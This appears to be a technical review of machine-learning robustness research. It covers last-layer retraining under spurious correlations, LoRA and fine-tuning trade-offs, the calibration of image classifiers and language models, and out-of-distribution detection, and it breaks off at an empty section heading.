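Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, tested whether Group DRO learns better features than ordinary training. On Waterbirds, Group DRO reached 90.6% accuracy on the worst group, against 68.8% for ordinary training. After they retrained the last layer of both networks, Group DRO scored 90.0% and ordinary training scored 91.1%. Most of Group DRO's advantage therefore came from its output layer.

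Many of the useful features came from pretraining. A ResNet-50 that had never trained on Waterbirds reached 88.2% with only a new output layer. Across architectures, models with higher ordinary accuracy generally had higher worst-group accuracy after retraining, and Izmailov and colleagues saw no qualitative difference between transformers and convolutional networks. But on chest X-rays, retraining the last layer often failed to improve the model.

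A new output layer can't use a feature that the backbone has lost. Kirichenko and colleagues tested an extreme case, joining pictures of digits to pictures of cars and trucks so that the digit perfectly predicted the vehicle in training. A new output layer could not recover the vehicle accurately. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky point out in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (2024) that networks sometimes discard important attributes towards the last layer. They trained the new classifier on features from all layers and significantly improved worst-group accuracy on several standard datasets.

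### Tests since 2025

More recent work doesn't support freezing the backbone as a general rule. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) compares seven strategies on six kinds of image, including photographs and quick drawings. Under distribution shift, linear probing scored lowest, at 61%, and full fine-tuning highest, at 73%. Kumar and colleagues found the opposite on average. Their theory could explain the 2025 result if the pretrained features suited these tasks poorly, but that would need a separate test.

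Even a strong current backbone may need its weights updated. *Stranger Things* (2026) tests DINOv3 on objects in unusual surroundings, using training images that place objects in atypical scenes. When only the output layer was trained, the best result, from a single training run, still left a gap of 6.0 points between typical and atypical surroundings. Full fine-tuning with a similar method essentially removed the gap (−0.8 points).

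Training the output layer first still helps in some cases. *PAGE* (2026), which also uses DINOv3, estimates where people in a picture are looking. Updating the backbone from the start made the system less accurate, but updating it after training the output network made the system more accurate. The second approach follows the LP-FT sequence, although the experiment did not test distribution shift. But *Exploiting Layer Normalization Fine-tuning in Visual Transformer Foundation Models for Classification* (2025) reports that LP-FT often makes CLIP-type and DINOv2 backbones worse when the new task has little training data.

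Weight averaging is also used on language models. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) applies WiSE-FT to Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google. On competition mathematics, averaging raised the chance that at least one of several attempts was correct. This benefit differs from robustness to shifted inputs, but in both cases averaging recovers something that fine-tuning had reduced.

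### Does low-rank adaptation limit the damage?

Many developers now fine-tune large models with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). They freeze each chosen weight matrix W and learn a correction to it:

W′ = W + CD

If W is 1,024 × 1,024 and the rank is 4, C is 1,024 × 4 and D is 4 × 1,024. Together, C and D have 8,192 trainable numbers, compared with about a million in W. A low rank limits the number of directions in which the layer can change, but not the size of the change, so feature distortion is still possible. In the two-number example above, the harmful change to the backbone had a rank of only one.

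Still, a lower rank seems to preserve more robustness. *Fine Tuning without Catastrophic Forgetting via Selective Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) fine-tunes CLIP on ImageNet at ranks from 4 to 256 and finds that robustness to distribution shift tends to fall as the rank rises. Developers often choose higher ranks to improve ordinary accuracy, so they may face the same trade-off as with full fine-tuning.

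A low rank need not reduce ordinary accuracy much. *LoRA Enhanced Contrastive Learning with SAS Vision Transformers* (2026) found that updating 0.26% of a large transformer's weights gave results statistically indistinguishable from updating all of them, and that ranks above 4 brought no benefit. But with three runs per setting, the experiment could have missed a modest difference, and it did not measure robustness to shift.

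*Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* applies a rank limit to the output layer instead, to correct errors on groups that nobody has labelled. Its method, MARLA, leaves the backbone unchanged and works in three steps:

1. It gives each held-out example a weight proportional to e^(γ(1 − p)), where p is the model's probability for the correct label and γ is a positive setting. Examples that the model handles badly therefore count more.
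2. It finds the k directions in which the weighted features vary most, and stores them in a matrix V.
3. It adds AᵀVᵀz to the class scores, where z is the representation and A is the only part it trains.

With 2,048 features, two classes and k = 10, A has 20 numbers, while a full output layer has 4,096 weights. The small correction worked better than retraining the whole layer on all five datasets tested. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 90.1% with the correction and 82.0% with retraining. On a collection of chest X-rays, it was 75.3% with the correction and 56.4% with retraining.

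MARLA's results are closer to those of deep feature reweighting. Without group labels, deep feature reweighting reached 89.0% on Waterbirds and 75.8% on the X-rays, where it did slightly better than MARLA. On CelebA, it reached only 73.7%, compared with 82.8% for MARLA and the 88.3% that Kirichenko and colleagues obtained with group-balanced data. A rank-limited correction is therefore most useful when developers don't know which groups the model fails on.

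These image tests used ResNet-50, so they don't show how well MARLA works on a backbone such as DINOv3. It relies on the model's low confidence in the correct label to find the errors that matter, so wrong labels or poor calibration can misdirect it. Because MARLA changes only the class scores, it can't restore a feature that fine-tuning removed from the representation.

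## Are newer models better calibrated?

MARLA uses a model's confidence to find its errors, and many practical systems rely on confidence similarly. A clinic, for example, might accept a model's confident diagnoses and send the rest to a doctor. Studies of image classifiers have reached conflicting conclusions about whether confidence is more trustworthy in newer designs. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues reported in 2017 that the networks of the time were overconfident. Minderer and colleagues found in 2021 that newer designs were well calibrated, and Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that still newer ones were underconfident. Much of the conflict disappears after a simple correction called temperature scaling.

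### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides all of a model's class scores by the same positive number T, the temperature, before the softmax:

confidence = largest value of softmax(s / T)

Here s is the vector of class scores. If a model gives two classes scores of 2 and 0, its confidence is e² / (e² + 1), or 0.88. With T = 2 the confidence falls to 0.73, and with T = 0.5 it rises to 0.98. The same class keeps the highest score, so accuracy doesn't change. Developers choose the T that gives the lowest loss on held-out labelled data, usually from the same source as the training data.

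A single temperature moves all confidences in the same direction, so it can't correct a model that is overconfident about some classes and underconfident about others. Ao, Rueger and Siddharthan (2023), in *Two Sides of Miscalibration*, therefore adjusted the temperature separately for each class. Ordinary temperature scaling only reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) of an EfficientNet on ImageNet from 14.5% to 14.4%, while the class-by-class version reduced it to 1.4%. But unlike a single temperature, separate temperatures can change which class gets the highest score.

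Temperature scaling also helps researchers compare models. Two networks may have different ECEs only because one is slightly overconfident throughout, perhaps from being trained for too long. Scaling both networks removes that difference, so researchers can compare the calibration error that remains.

### Newer families with lower calibration error

Minderer and colleagues recount that the 2017 study found larger networks tended to be worse calibrated, and that calibration could worsen even as accuracy improved. If that trend had continued, each new generation of models would have been more accurate but would have given less trustworthy confidence estimates.

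Minderer and colleagues measured 180 models from 16 families and found no such general trend. Vision Transformers, BiT (the enlarged ResNets) and MLP-Mixer, a network that uses neither convolution nor attention, were both more accurate and better calibrated than older networks. Within most families, though, larger models had a slightly higher ECE on ordinary photographs. For instance, one Vision Transformer misclassified 19.4% of images and had an ECE of 0.010, while a larger one misclassified 11.8% and had an ECE of 0.017.

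Model size could not explain the differences between families, because Vision Transformers had a lower ECE than BiT networks of the same accuracy. The amount of pretraining data could not explain them either. After temperature scaling, a BiT ResNet-50 had an ECE of 0.0185 with 1.3 million pretraining images, 0.0182 with 12.8 million and 0.0185 with 300 million. Longer pretraining made BiT networks more accurate but slightly worse calibrated.

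Minderer and colleagues concluded from this that architecture is probably a major influence on calibration, and speculated that doing without convolution helps. They reached this conclusion by ruling out other explanations, but some remain. BiT and the Vision Transformer were also trained with different optimisers and regularisation, and the researchers did not retrain both designs with the same recipe.

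Chance alone also produces some measured calibration error. Minderer and colleagues sorted ImageNet predictions into 100 bins of 400 images. Even if a model is perfectly calibrated, its measured accuracy in a bin that size will differ from its true accuracy by about 0.02 on average when the true accuracy is 50%, and by about 0.009 when it is 95%. Chance therefore tends to inflate the ECE of less accurate models more. Among BiT networks, the more accurate ones appeared better or worse calibrated depending on the number of bins. The ranking of model families was more stable and largely held for other measures of calibration.

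For many uses, accuracy matters more than calibration differences of this size. Minderer and colleagues considered a user who pays a fixed cost to hand a doubtful image to a person and a higher cost for each error. They compared two BiT networks, where one was 8 points more accurate and the other had an ECE 0.009 lower. The more accurate network was cheaper overall unless the user handed over more than about 70% of the images.

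### Underconfident image models

Hekler and colleagues tested three models they call current (ConvNeXt and the transformers BEiT and EVA) and three older ones (a ResNet-50, a Vision Transformer and a Swin Transformer). The current models are now several years old. ConvNeXt classified 86.2% of ImageNet photographs correctly, with an ECE of 0.094. The Vision Transformer was less accurate, at 81.8%, but better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.038.

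The newer models' confidences were too low. Temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's ECE to 0.016 and the Vision Transformer's to 0.021, so most of ConvNeXt's error came from confidence that was too low overall, which a single temperature could correct. After scaling, the more accurate model was at least as well calibrated.

Ao and colleagues had seen the same tendency in a wider range of models. ECE doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, so they used a signed score that does. By this score, 9 of 13 ImageNet models were underconfident. Underconfidence is usually safer than overconfidence, but it can create unnecessary work. If a hospital sends every prediction below a fixed confidence to a specialist, it will send many correct ones when the model is underconfident.

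### When two errors cancel

The newer models' advantage in calibration seems to be even larger on shifted images. Hekler and colleagues found that ECE on ImageNet-V2 was 0.022 to 0.037 lower than on ordinary ImageNet for the three current models, and 0.016 to 0.051 higher for the older ones. On artificially corrupted images, the current models' ECE fell as the corruption became more severe, even though they made more errors.

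Minderer and colleagues had already explained how this can happen without any improvement in calibration. Under distribution shift, a model's accuracy usually falls faster than its confidence. This makes an overconfident model worse, but it can bring an underconfident model's confidence closer to its accuracy. Suppose a model has 86% accuracy and an average confidence of 77%. On corrupted images, its accuracy falls to 60% and its confidence to 58%, so the gap shrinks from 9 points to 2. The model's original underconfidence and the slower fall in its confidence nearly cancel, but only around this level of corruption.

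In the 2021 study, one family of EfficientNets had lower ECE on more heavily corrupted images. But after temperature scaling on ordinary images, the ECE of every family, including this one, rose as the corruption increased.

The same cancellation explains why temperature scaling can make calibration worse. In the example, scaling would raise the confidence on ordinary images to about 86%. If it also raised the confidence on corrupted images from 58% to 68%, the model would be overconfident on them by 8 points. Hekler and colleagues observed this with EVA, where temperature scaling increased the ECE by 0.018 on the fourth of five levels of corruption and by 0.034 on the fifth. More elaborate corrections also worsened EVA's calibration at these levels. Corrections improved ConvNeXt's calibration on ImageNet-V2 but worsened it on ImageNet-A, where the shift is much larger.

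Hekler and colleagues acknowledge that cancellation explains part of the newer models' advantage, but it doesn't explain all of it. Even after correction, the newer models had a lower ECE than the older ones under severe shift, and their confidence rose less relative to their accuracy. Minderer and colleagues also found that, after temperature scaling, ECE increased more slowly with corruption for Vision Transformers and MLP-Mixer than for other families.

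Some of this remaining advantage probably comes from higher accuracy. Across shifted test sets, Minderer and colleagues found that models with fewer errors generally had a lower ECE. For some families, the relationship closely followed a curve of the form

ECE = a × (error rate)^k

with fitted numbers a and k. But the relationship differed consistently between families, so two models with the same error rate could still differ in calibration.

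### Architecture, label smoothing and data mixing

Label smoothing is a change to the training targets that makes models less confident. Ordinary training gives the correct class a target of 1 and every other class a target of 0. With K classes and a smoothing amount ε, the targets become

1 − ε + ε/K for the correct class, and ε/K for each of the others

If a class is correct with true probability q, a network that minimises the smoothed loss will give it a probability of (1 − ε)q + ε/K. With K = 1,000 classes, ε = 0.1 and q = 0.95, that is about 0.855. Fitting the smoothed targets exactly therefore makes the network underconfident.

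Minderer and colleagues tested the effect of label smoothing by training EfficientNets that differed only in the amount of smoothing. Before temperature scaling, the networks with smoothing had the lowest ECE, and the best amount depended on how corrupted the test images were. After scaling, the network without smoothing had the lowest ECE at every level of corruption, and ResNets behaved similarly. Label smoothing therefore shifts a model's confidence much as a temperature does, but the size of the shift is not fitted to the data. Minderer and colleagues recommend training without label smoothing and scaling afterwards. The EfficientNets in their larger comparison, which were underconfident, were also the only family trained with label smoothing.

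Data mixing, as in MixUp, might have a similar effect. An image that blends 70% of a hound with 30% of a mop has targets of 0.7 and 0.3, so a network that trains mostly on blends rarely has to give any class a probability close to 1. It may then also give less extreme probabilities for unmixed photographs. That would help an overconfident network and could harm one that is already underconfident. None of these studies varied mixing alone, so it is unknown how much mixing contributes to the underconfidence of ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA. Hekler and colleagues did not separate the effects of architecture, pretraining data, augmentation and regularisation, which they say would require extensive retraining.

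Architecture alone does not seem to determine whether a model is over- or underconfident. In the comparison by Ao and colleagues, the underconfident models included transformers such as DeiT and Swin, but also the convolutional networks EfficientNet and ConvMixer. The overconfident ones were three older convolutional networks and the original Vision Transformer. Temperature scaling can also affect released versions of the same design differently. It had little effect on the Swin Transformer that Hekler and colleagues tested, and they suspected that something in the design was responsible. But it reduced the ECE of the version that Ao and colleagues tested from 8.7% to 2.1%.

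Medical images provide a more direct test, because Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned several of the same architectures themselves. They used breast ultrasound, chest X-rays, skin lesion photographs and retinal scans, in datasets of 780 to 109,309 images, and trained each model from ImageNet weights using the LP-FT sequence. They also corrupted the skin images. ConvNeXt and BEiT, whose ECE had fallen on corrupted ImageNet photographs, now had a higher ECE when corruption caused more errors. Hekler and colleagues infer from this reversal that the earlier pattern came mainly from training, particularly extensive pretraining on similar images.

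On all four datasets of ordinary medical images, ResNet and ConvNeXt were more accurate and better calibrated than the Vision Transformer and BEiT. Minderer and colleagues had expected the reverse from their ImageNet results. Hekler and colleagues suggest that convolution suits medical images because it starts from local patterns such as edges and textures, which standardised scans share. The experiment can't confirm this, since the starting weights came from different pretraining recipes and only one model represented each design. The smallest dataset also leaves few images for testing. Still, a developer working on such scans has little reason to expect better calibration from a transformer.

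### When training produces calibration

Training does not aim at calibration directly, but the usual loss favours it. A loss is called proper if its average is lowest when the probability a model gives equals the true one. The classification loss −ln p is proper. Suppose a model gives its predictions a probability of 0.9 and is right 80% of the time. With only two classes, its average loss is

−0.8 ln 0.9 − 0.2 ln 0.1 = 0.545

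Lowering the probability from 0.9 to 0.8 reduces the loss to 0.500, and any other probability gives a higher loss. Squared error is also proper. Accuracy does not reward this change, because the number of correct answers stays the same.

With unlimited data, a model that reached the lowest possible value of a proper loss would be perfectly calibrated, but real networks never reach it. Błasiok and colleagues showed in 2023 that a much weaker condition is enough for a model to be nearly calibrated: no simple adjustment of its outputs would lower its loss by much. Such a model may still make many errors, as long as fixing them would take more than adjusting its probabilities. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) builds on this result.

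Temperature scaling is one such adjustment. Its large effect on ConvNeXt suggests that the ordinary loss could still be reduced easily after training. Label smoothing can cause this because the network then minimises a loss with different targets.

Long training is another cause. Nakkiran and colleagues, following Błasiok and colleagues, point out that developers of image classifiers care mainly about the number of errors, so they often keep training while that number falls, even if the loss on test data has begun to rise. The network can then become increasingly confident in its remaining mistakes. Developers of language models watch the test loss and stop before it rises. On this account, the calibration of image models has varied so much because their training practices varied, and a new architecture would not necessarily change it.

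The condition applies to the data on which the loss is low. It may not hold on shifted data, where an adjustment that would not have helped in training could greatly reduce the loss.

### Confidence in the meaning of an answer

A base language model, which has had only pretraining, learns by predicting the next token with the same kind of loss. Earlier work had found such models well calibrated on single tokens, such as the letter of a multiple-choice answer. But the answer to an open question can take many wordings. A model might answer "Canberra" or "The capital is Canberra", and a user can learn little about the shared answer from the probability of either exact text.

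Nakkiran and colleagues therefore measured semantic calibration, which concerns the meaning of an answer. They proceeded in four steps:

1. They gave the model a question, preceded by five worked examples, and sampled 50 answers.
2. They reduced each answer to a short form. For most mathematics tasks, a simple program extracted the final result. For other questions, a second language model extracted the answer and grouped those with the same meaning.
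3. They took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 answers mean Canberra, 12 mean Sydney and 3 mean Melbourne, the confidence is 0.70.
4. They checked whether the largest group was correct, and compared confidence with accuracy over all questions.

Nothing in pretraining asks for this kind of calibration. To explain why it might appear anyway, Nakkiran and colleagues apply the condition on simple adjustments to whole answers. Suppose that the largest group is correct only 60% of the time on questions where its share is 0.70. The model could lower its loss by reducing the probability of every answer z in that group:

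new probability of z ∝ old probability of z × e^τ

With e^τ = 0.64 and the weights of all other answers unchanged, the group's share drops to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30) = 0.60. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated in this sense exactly when no such adjustment would lower its loss.

They then assume that pretraining finds any loss reduction that is easy for the model to learn. But a model writes one token at a time, so to make the whole Canberra group less likely, it must change the probability of the first token. This requires it to estimate, before it has written anything, how often its answers will end up in that group, though not whether Canberra is right. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that the adjustment takes only a small extra computation if such estimates are available throughout the answer. They have not fully proved that training will find this adjustment, so the whole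 mechanism remains a conjecture.

It leads to three predictions. Base models should be calibrated when they answer directly. Reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of outputs that earn a high reward, can break calibration because its objective is not a proper loss. Chain-of-thought reasoning, in which the model writes out intermediate steps, can break it too, because the model often cannot predict the answer to a long calculation before starting it.

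### Tests of the three predictions

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 tests on open models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion weights. The datasets included two of mathematics problems and two of factual questions. Nearly all the base models, even those with fewer than a billion weights, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, and calibration error showed no correlation with accuracy. Some earlier studies found that calibration improves with size, but they measured next-token probabilities on multiple-choice questions.

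Many models that had been trained further to follow instructions were miscalibrated, usually through overconfidence. These models differ in much besides reinforcement learning, so Nakkiran and colleagues also compared three versions of Mistral-7B. The base model was fairly well calibrated, and so was a second version that had also been trained to imitate written example answers with the ordinary next-token loss. The third version had gone through an additional stage, direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers, and it was significantly miscalibrated. All three had the same architecture, so the change came from the training. This comparison covers only one family of models, but it agrees with the theory, since only the additional stage used a loss that is not proper.

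Reasoning had a different effect on mathematics problems, where base models that were calibrated when they answered immediately became underconfident when they wrote out their steps. On a set of school problems, the most common answer was almost always correct but often made up only a modest share of the model's answers. If 30 of 50 calculations reach the right answer, the confidence in that answer is 0.60, even though the majority answer might be right on nearly every problem.

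This kind of miscalibration is less worrying than it sounds. When the largest group is almost always right, its share is close to the chance that any single calculation is right, so a user who runs the model once could still find the number useful. It understates only the reliability of the majority vote. Instruction-trained models that reasoned step by step were also underconfident on the school problems, but they were overconfident on harder competition-style problems, which gives users more reason to worry.

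Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the proposed mechanism more directly. For five sizes of Qwen2.5 and three styles of answer on the school problems, they trained small LoRA corrections to predict, from the question alone, how a base model's own answers would be distributed. Where the correction could learn the distribution well, the original model tended to be well calibrated. The distribution was hard to learn for models that reasoned step by step and for the smallest model when it answered in full sentences. This correlation across 15 cases supports the mechanism but does not isolate it, because most of the contrast comes from step-by-step reasoning.

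The theory also assumes that the questions resemble the pretraining data. Nakkiran and colleagues expect it to fail, for example, on questions about common misconceptions, where the most frequent answer in human text is often wrong.

### Training stated confidence

If reinforcement learning can damage calibration because its reward ignores probabilities, developers might repair calibration by changing the reward. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) changes the reward to calibrate the confidence that a model writes as a number. Its models write one confidence estimate before reasoning and another after the answer.

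The two numbers have different targets. During training, the model makes several attempts at each problem. Suppose 6 of 8 attempts succeed. The target for the first confidence is then 0.75 in every attempt, because the model has seen only the problem. The target for the second is 1 in the successful attempts and 0 in the others. Each confidence p with target t earns the reward

1 − (p − t)²

Squared error is a proper scoring rule, so the model does best when its second confidence matches the actual chance that the finished answer is right. An added reward for correct answers keeps the model from giving wrong answers with low confidence, which would otherwise also receive a high reward.

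Finlay and colleagues trained two models, with 7 and 30 billion weights, on mathematics problems with numerical answers. They compared CALIBER with simplified versions of methods that train only one confidence. The table gives the ECE on held-out problems of the same kind and on three unfamiliar tests: GPQA (difficult science questions), TriviaQA and SimpleQA (obscure facts).

| Test | Model | Starting model | Reward for correctness only | Best single-confidence method | CALIBER |
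|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 7B | 0.208 | 0.211 | 0.059 | 0.028 |
| GPQA | 7B | 0.419 | 0.609 | 0.127 | 0.093 |
| TriviaQA | 7B | 0.276 | 0.317 | 0.121 | 0.082 |
| SimpleQA | 7B | 0.720 | 0.789 | 0.464 | 0.296 |
| Mathematics | 30B | 0.137 | 0.162 | 0.023 | 0.022 |
| GPQA | 30B | 0.248 | 0.400 | 0.090 | 0.025 |
| TriviaQA | 30B | 0.298 | 0.418 | 0.119 | 0.111 |
| SimpleQA | 30B | 0.887 | 0.942 | 0.374 | 0.399 |

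Rewarding only correct answers increased the ECE in all eight cases, generally by more on the unfamiliar tests. CALIBER greatly reduced the ECE with little loss of accuracy. On the mathematics problems, it scored 0.9 points lower than correctness-only training with the smaller model and 1.6 points lower with the larger one.

The calibration transferred from mathematics to science and trivia, but only partly to SimpleQA. Both models answered about 5% of the SimpleQA questions correctly, so an ECE of 0.30 or 0.40 still means severe overconfidence. The mathematics results may be slightly too favourable, because Finlay and colleagues used the same problems to select which stage of each training run to report. They did not select again for the other tests.

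Confidence scores can have a low ECE and still barely separate right answers from wrong ones. The best single-confidence method for the larger model on mathematics had an ECE of 0.023, but its AUROC was 0.508, barely above guessing. It gave nearly the same confidence to every problem. CALIBER had almost the same ECE with an AUROC of 0.797.

Finlay and colleagues also swapped the two targets, using the success rate as the target for confidence after the answer and the individual result as the target for confidence before it. With the swapped targets, the smaller model did slightly better on the mathematics problems (an ECE of 0.024 against 0.028), but both models did worse on all three unfamiliar tests. The choice of target therefore seems to matter most for transfer, although Finlay and colleagues have not established why.

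### Training the spread of answers

In *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026) found that the stated confidence of a Llama model could vary even when its answer stayed the same. The model had been trained with reinforcement learning for stated confidence. Their method trains the distribution of answers instead of using a stated number.

The model produces eight answers to each question. A correct answer receives a reward equal to the share of the other seven that agree with it, and a wrong answer receives a reward equal to the share that disagree with it. Suppose four of the eight are wrong. If those four are identical, each disagrees only with the four correct answers, so its reward is 4/7, or 0.57. If the four wrong answers all differ, each receives a reward of 1. The method therefore discourages the model from repeating the same wrong answer, which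 would look like confidence. A separate reward for correctness is still necessary, because a model with no correct answers could receive the full agreement reward by making its wrong answers all different.

Yu and colleagues then compute confidence from semantic entropy, a measure of how widely the answers spread over different meanings:

confidence = e^(−H), where H = −Σ_m P_m ln P_m

P_m is the share of answers with meaning m. If all eight answers agree, the confidence is 1. If six have one meaning and two have another, H is 0.56 and the confidence is 0.57. If all eight have different meanings, the confidence is 0.125.

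The agreement reward is linear, unlike the squared-error reward in CALIBER. It pushes agreement as high as possible for right answers and as low as possible for wrong ones, so it does not guarantee that confidence will match accuracy. Yu and colleagues tested the reward on three language models trained on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions. The last three columns of the table show their average ECEs on three other question sets, TriviaQA, MS MARCO and NQ-Open.

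| Model | HotpotQA, before | HotpotQA, correctness reward | HotpotQA, both rewards | Other sets, before | Other sets, correctness reward | Other sets, both rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.295 | 0.257 | 0.098 | 0.132 | 0.162 | 0.111 |
| Qwen | 0.305 | 0.301 | 0.115 | 0.244 | 0.243 | 0.109 |
| Mistral | 0.256 | 0.253 | 0.097 | 0.182 | 0.190 | 0.141 |

On HotpotQA, the combined rewards cut the ECE by more than 60% for every model. On the other three sets, the reduction was 55% for Qwen, 22% for Mistral and 15% for Llama. The averages that Yu and colleagues emphasise cover all four sets, including HotpotQA, so they overstate the transfer for Llama and Mistral. Llama was also less accurate on HotpotQA with both rewards (27.0%) than with the correctness reward alone (30.8%).

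A rival method that trains stated confidence was almost as well calibrated on Mistral, with an average ECE of 0.133 against 0.130 over the four sets. But it was much less accurate on the three unfamiliar sets, and on NQ-Open it answered 19.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 42.7%.

All four sets contain factual questions, so these results concern transfer to new sources of questions. CALIBER was tested on a larger change of task, from numerical problems to science and general knowledge. The two methods' ECE values are not comparable, because one evaluates a number the model writes and the other evaluates the agreement among its answers.

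## Can a model's features reveal an unfamiliar input?

A well-calibrated model can still be confident about an input that has no right answer, such as a coyote shown to a dog-breed classifier. Most out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors flag such inputs using either the confidence or the features of a trained classifier, without retraining it.

### Confidence and distance

The simplest detector flags inputs with low confidence, measured by the maximum softmax probability:

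confidence(x) = max_c p(c|x)

Other detectors measure how far an input's features z are from those of the training images. A common choice is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

D(x) = min_c (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

Here μ_c is the average of the features in class c, and the matrix Σ describes how features vary within a class. Dividing by this variation gives more weight to deviations in directions where training images differ little.

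Suppose a classifier has two features, z₁ and z₂. Cats are centred on (2, 0) and dogs on (−2, 0), and within each class the features have variances of 1 and 0.25. If the classes are equally common and each has a Gaussian distribution, the probability of "cat" is 1 / (1 + e^(−4z₁)).

| Picture | Features | Confidence | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cat | (1, 0.5) | 0.98 | 1 + 0.25/0.25 = 2 |
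| Cat and dog together | (0, 0) | 0.50 | 4 |
| Aeroplane | (2, 3) | 0.9997 | 0 + 9/0.25 = 36 |

The aeroplane gets the highest confidence because the classifier doesn't use the second feature, which is no help in telling cats from dogs. A confidence threshold of 0.9 would flag only the picture of the two animals, while a distance threshold of 10 would flag only the aeroplane.

### When different inputs get the same features

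Distance reveals the aeroplane as unfamiliar in this example only because the backbone kept the second feature. Without that feature, the aeroplane would lie exactly at the centre of the cats. Ordinary training doesn't prevent this problem, called feature collapse, because it rewards a network only for separating the known classes.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) show in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a model's features can fail to distinguish unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. They trained a ResNet-18 to 95% accuracy on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats'. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of only 0.537, barely better than guessing.

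One remedy is to change the architecture so that inputs that differ keep different features. Jeremiah Liu and colleagues took this approach in 2020 with SNGP (spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process). It uses residual layers, which add a correction g(x) to their input, so that h(x) = x + g(x). If the correction never changes by more than c times the change in the input, with c below 1, then

(1 − c)‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ (1 + c)‖x − x′‖

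The left side prevents the layer from mapping two different inputs to the same point. SNGP enforces the limit by rescaling any weight matrix that stretches its inputs too much. It also replaces the output layer with an approximate Gaussian process, which becomes less certain as an input moves away from the training data. On image and text tasks, SNGP detected unfamiliar inputs better than other single-network methods and about as well as an ensemble of separately trained networks. Van Amersfoort and colleagues showed in 2021 that a Gaussian process output layer does not prevent feature collapse by itself, and they constrained the backbone in a similar way.

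The guarantee weakens with depth. With c = 0.5, each layer can halve a distance, so ten layers can shrink it by a factor of 1,024. A layer with fewer outputs than inputs can't preserve every distance at all. Distances between raw images are also a poor guide to meaning, since moving a dog slightly can change more pixels than replacing it with a similar-looking wolf. Li and colleagues point out that designers build networks whose predictions stay the same under harmless changes, but a detector of changed inputs needs some trace of those changes.

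### What pretraining adds

Pretraining can reduce feature collapse without constraining the layers, because a network that has learned to distinguish many kinds of objects has more features that might distinguish a new kind. Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan reported in 2021 that large pretrained transformers greatly improved detection of new classes that resemble the known ones.

Li and colleagues found a similar benefit across 54 models. Detection generally improved with ImageNet accuracy, but above about 75%, models of similar accuracy differed more in detection, and their pretraining data mattered more. Some of the best models had been pretrained on the larger version of ImageNet, which also supplied the unfamiliar pictures in one test, ImageNet-OOD. These models had therefore already learned about the supposedly new classes. A developer can't count on this advantage without knowing in advance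 what the unfamiliar inputs will be.

The standard benchmark, OpenOOD, divides unfamiliar images into near-OOD images, whose classes resemble the known ones, and far-OOD images, such as textures. *Don't Replace, Complement* (Shin and Kim, 2026) reports results on its current version with ImageNet as the familiar data. The table gives the AUROC of four detectors on three backbones.

| Detector | ResNet-50, near | ResNet-50, far | ViT-B/16, near | ViT-B/16, far | Swin-T, near | Swin-T, far |
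|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| ASH | 0.78 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.45 |

The best detector depends on the backbone. ASH, which removes or rescales some of the features, performs best on ResNet-50 but near or below chance on the two transformers. The Mahalanobis distance seems to work better on transformers, but most of that advantage disappears with Mahalanobis++, which first scales every feature vector to the same length. A detector may therefore score poorly because it doesn't suit the backbone, even when the features contain useful information.

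Changing the training loss seems less promising. *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification* (2026) compared the usual classification loss with three alternatives on OpenOOD and found the usual loss the most reliable overall. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) notes that developers designed and tuned most detectors on ordinary photographs, so detectors may also need new settings for other kinds of input.

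### A harder test from inside ImageNet

In most benchmarks, the unfamiliar images come from a different collection, so a detector might respond to differences in photographic style instead of the new class. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using labelling mistakes in ImageNet's own test photographs. It identifies 655 images that show something outside the 1,000 classes, such as a Denison barb, a fish that had been labelled as an electric ray. At least two annotators had to agree on each image.

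Their main measure is the false positive rate at 95% (FPR95). They set the threshold so the detector accepts 95% of familiar images, then measure the share of unfamiliar images it accepts. Guessing gives 95%, and lower is better. With the best of 21 detectors for each backbone, ResNet-50 accepted 80.2% of the unfamiliar images and a linear probe on DINOv3 accepted 64.4%. Large-scale pretraining therefore helped, though DINOv3 also differs in architecture and size. None of the combinations they tested, including zero-shot models that match images with text as CLIP does, got below 51%.

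These images are harder than a random sample of unfamiliar objects, because the people who labelled ImageNet had already mislabelled each one. More than half show a close relative of the class in the original label, such as another breed. ImageNet's training photographs went through a similar labelling process, so the classifiers may have learned some of the same mistakes. For one strong backbone, the best FPR95 was 3.8 times higher on this set than on NINCO, one of OpenOOD's near-OOD sets.

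### Do detectors answer the wrong question?

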